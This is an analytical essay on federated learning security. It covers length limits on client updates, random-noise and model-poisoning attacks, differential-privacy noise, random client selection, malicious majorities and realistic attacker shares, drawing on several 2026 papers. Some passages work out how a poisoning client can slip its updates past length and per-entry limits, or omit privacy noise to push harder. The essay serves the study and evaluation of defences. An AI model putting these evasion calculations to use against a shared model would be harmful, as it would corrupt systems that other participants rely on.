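Limiting each submission to a length of 15 stops the very large submissions that ruin a plain average in one round. It also makes boosting beyond that length useless. Noise within the limit does little harm, since with 100 clients, one client's noise shifts the average in a random direction by at most 0.15.

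Attackers that push in the same direction every round are only weakened, because the limit caps the update they can use to hold the global model in place. In the earlier toy model, an attacker has a share a of the weight, and a fraction r of the distance to the honest optimum remains after a round of honest training. If the limit is L, the attacker can hold the global model at a distance of at most

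a·L / ((1 − a)(1 − r))

from the optimum. With a = 0.05, L = 15 and r = 0.9, the distance is 7.9. With r = 0.99, it is 79. Without a limit, there is no maximum. A distance of 7.9 spread over a million parameters would hardly matter, but concentrated in one class's bias it could change many answers.

A second limit, on the largest entry, makes this attack harder. If no entry may exceed 0.1, a client can raise the bias for 9 by only 0.1 per round instead of 15. But the client can also raise each of the 128 weights that lead to the score for 9 by 0.1. If the features for an image add up to 60, this raises the score by 6, or by 0.3 per round after averaging over 20 clients. The update has a length of only about 1.1, so it passes both limits.

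*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) has clients prove that their updates are close to a fixed length, with a small allowance for rounding. This requirement also excludes a free-rider who sends zeros, but it cannot exclude random noise of the right length, because the proof doesn't check the update's direction.

### Honest clients that add noise

Honest clients may add noise to their updates to protect their data. Differential privacy limits how much a published result can depend on any one client, typically by capping the length of each update and adding Gaussian noise in proportion to the cap. Chen and colleagues report that 12 of 14 federated-learning platforms support it. Li and colleagues' detector treats added noise as an attack, although they mention that noise can protect privacy.

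Suppose 1,000 clients cap their updates to the digit network at a length of 11 and want the sum to contain noise with a standard deviation of 11 in every entry. Each client then adds noise with a standard deviation of 11/√1,000 ≈ 0.35. That noise has a length of about 381, or 35 times the cap. A client that skips training and sends only the noise therefore sends a vector with practically the same length and direction as if it had trained.

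This confusion does little damage by itself, since the fake client adds no more noise than an honest one and only fails to contribute. The bigger problem is that a limit on the length of whole submissions must now allow lengths up to 381. An attacker that leaves out the noise can use all of that length to push in one direction, 35 times as hard as an honest client. Clients could prove the length of the update before adding noise, but they would then also have to prove that the noise was genuine. If the clients trust the server, they can avoid the problem by sending updates without noise, which the server checks and averages before adding the noise.

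### Clients without a history

A record of past behaviour is of little use if clients rarely return. If each round picks 1,000 phones at random from a million, the average phone takes part 0.5 times in 500 rounds. About 61% of phones never take part, 30% take part once, and only 9% more than once. In 10,000 rounds, the average phone takes part ten times, which would fill only two of the five-update intervals that Shalom and colleagues used for voting. Its previous submission would also be about 1,000 rounds old, so most of the change since then would come from the global model's progress.

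Random client selection hinders attackers as well as detectors. Chen and colleagues consider 100 clients, ten of which take part in each round. To have a 99% chance of getting at least four malicious clients into a round, an attacker must control about 70 of the 100. A particular client has only a one in 100,000 chance of being picked in all of five given rounds. Papers that let the same attackers take part in every round therefore overstate how often attackers can act under random selection, but they also give detectors longer records than the server would have.

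Several attackers can still divide an attack among themselves by sending the same false model whenever the server picks one of them. Each needs to take part only once, so no single client's record will show a pattern. The server can compare a new client's model with the others in the round, test its predictions or limit the size of the update, but it can't wait for a majority vote over several rounds.

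### Attackers in the majority

Robust averages need a majority of the clients in each round to be honest, which an honest majority overall does not guarantee. If 30% of all clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random, at least six of the ten are malicious in about one round in 21. With 1,000 clients per round, a malicious majority practically never occurs.

A majority that sends independent noise is less dangerous than one that agrees on a false model. Suppose six of ten clients send huge noise and the four honest updates are close together. Krum can still find the honest updates because they form the tightest group, provided the server allows for six attackers, although its guarantee no longer applies. The coordinate-wise median does worse. In about 22% of the parameters, at least five of the six noise values fall on the same side of the honest ones and pull the median away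 from them. If the six clients instead send 100 in every entry, their submissions are identical, and both rules choose them.

The server needs outside evidence to recognise an honest minority. The method in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* needs only an honest server with trustworthy data and one honest client. If the server has no data, a trusted client can temporarily take its role. But Zhang and colleagues point out that privacy rules often make a trusted dataset hard to obtain. *FedGuard* warns that defences based on trusted data deteriorate when clients' data differ greatly or most clients are malicious.

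### How many attackers are realistic?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that most research assumes far too many attackers. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would control 250 million phones. They consider 0.1% a realistic upper limit for attackers who can only alter data, and 0.01% for attackers who can change the submissions themselves, because changing submissions requires breaking into the device. Even 0.01% of a billion is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at the paper's estimate of $25 each.

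The tests used much stronger attacks than random noise. When the server limited the length of updates, the malicious clients knew the limit, trained to increase the model's error and scaled their updates to exactly the permitted length. The limit kept the loss of accuracy below one percentage point on three datasets when up to 1% of clients were malicious. It did about as well as Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, which require more computation. In a longer test with 5,000 rounds and 0.1% malicious clients, accuracy fell by less than five points with the length limit and was unaffected with the other two rules. Random noise of the same length should do less harm than these attacks, so the results are good evidence that a simple limit can handle crude attacks by a tiny minority.

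The paper also calls plain averaging "highly robust" at realistic shares of attackers, but the evidence for this is much weaker. It measures accuracy by the global model's best round. Under plain averaging, attackers multiplied their updates by up to 10²⁰, and the paper says that selecting even one attacker prevents any further learning. The best accuracy therefore mostly reflects how far training got before an attacker first took part.

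In the test on handwritten characters, the server picked 50 of 34,000 clients in each of 500 rounds. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, one takes part about once every 200 rounds, and the chance that at least one takes part before the end is 92%. The final model would then usually be useless, even though an earlier version worked. With 1,000 phones per round and the same share of malicious clients, an attacker would take part about every ten rounds, which leaves the model little time to learn. The paper gives two different figures for the loss on this dataset, ten points in the introduction and about two in the results. The result is reassuring only if the server notices the collapse, restores an earlier model and keeps the attacker from returning.

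Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely among hospitals or banks because these participants have contracts and professionally maintained software. This is reasonable for deliberate attacks, but contracts don't prevent bugs. One faulty hospital among ten takes part in every round and has a tenth of the weight if all have equally many patients. A faulty software update could also affect far more than 0.01% of phones at once, without anyone breaking into them.

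In a study published in March 2026, Chen and colleagues also set out to test attacks under practical conditions. They simulated 100 clients, picked ten at random per round and made 1% to 10% of the clients malicious. That is at least 100 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning. The clients differed in their data, computing power and connections, and the attackers did not boost their updates.

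The study's software includes a Gaussian noise attack and nine other untargeted attacks, but the published results cover only backdoors, whose success became less stable and varied more between datasets under practical conditions. The study therefore provides no evidence about how well noise attacks work in practice. It does propose a better way to measure them, by averaging the loss of accuracy over the last tenth of the rounds. By that measure, a model that worked well until an attacker ruined it halfway through training would count as a failure.

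### What stopping a crude attack proves

Crude attacks are a sensible first test of a defence. One that can't stop huge random parameters offers little protection, and the test can expose bad settings, such as a trimmed mean that removes too few values. Faulty clients also send crude submissions by accident, so a defence that handles only crude submissions is still useful to a group of hospitals that trust each other.

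Random noise also makes exact analysis possible. In *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing*, Lari, Arablouei and Werner (2026) studied clients that send a random M of their D parameters each round. They proved that this reduces the expected squared length of a malicious client's noise in the average to M/D of its usual value. If clients send a tenth of their parameters, the noise is typically about a third as long. Honest training also slows down, so sending fewer parameters doesn't always help. Lari and colleagues note that the proof covers only noise that is independent of which parameters are sent, and that an attacker who sees the selection could adapt to it.

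Success against noise is weak evidence that a defence is secure. Even the medoid, a rule with no guarantee against malicious machines, withstood noise in Xie and colleagues' experiments. More careful attackers keep their submissions within the spread of honest ones, so a defence that only removes outliers may miss them.

Shejwalkar and colleagues criticise earlier work on robust averages for testing only very preliminary attacks. In their own tests with 10% malicious clients, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy on handwritten characters than the simple length limit did, although the trimmed mean has a theoretical guarantee for up to 25% malicious clients.

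Tests with many crude attackers are also a poor measure of false alarms. Detectors that set their threshold at the mean error illustrate this. Measuring false alarms requires a run without attackers, in which some of the honest clients should have data from only one class.
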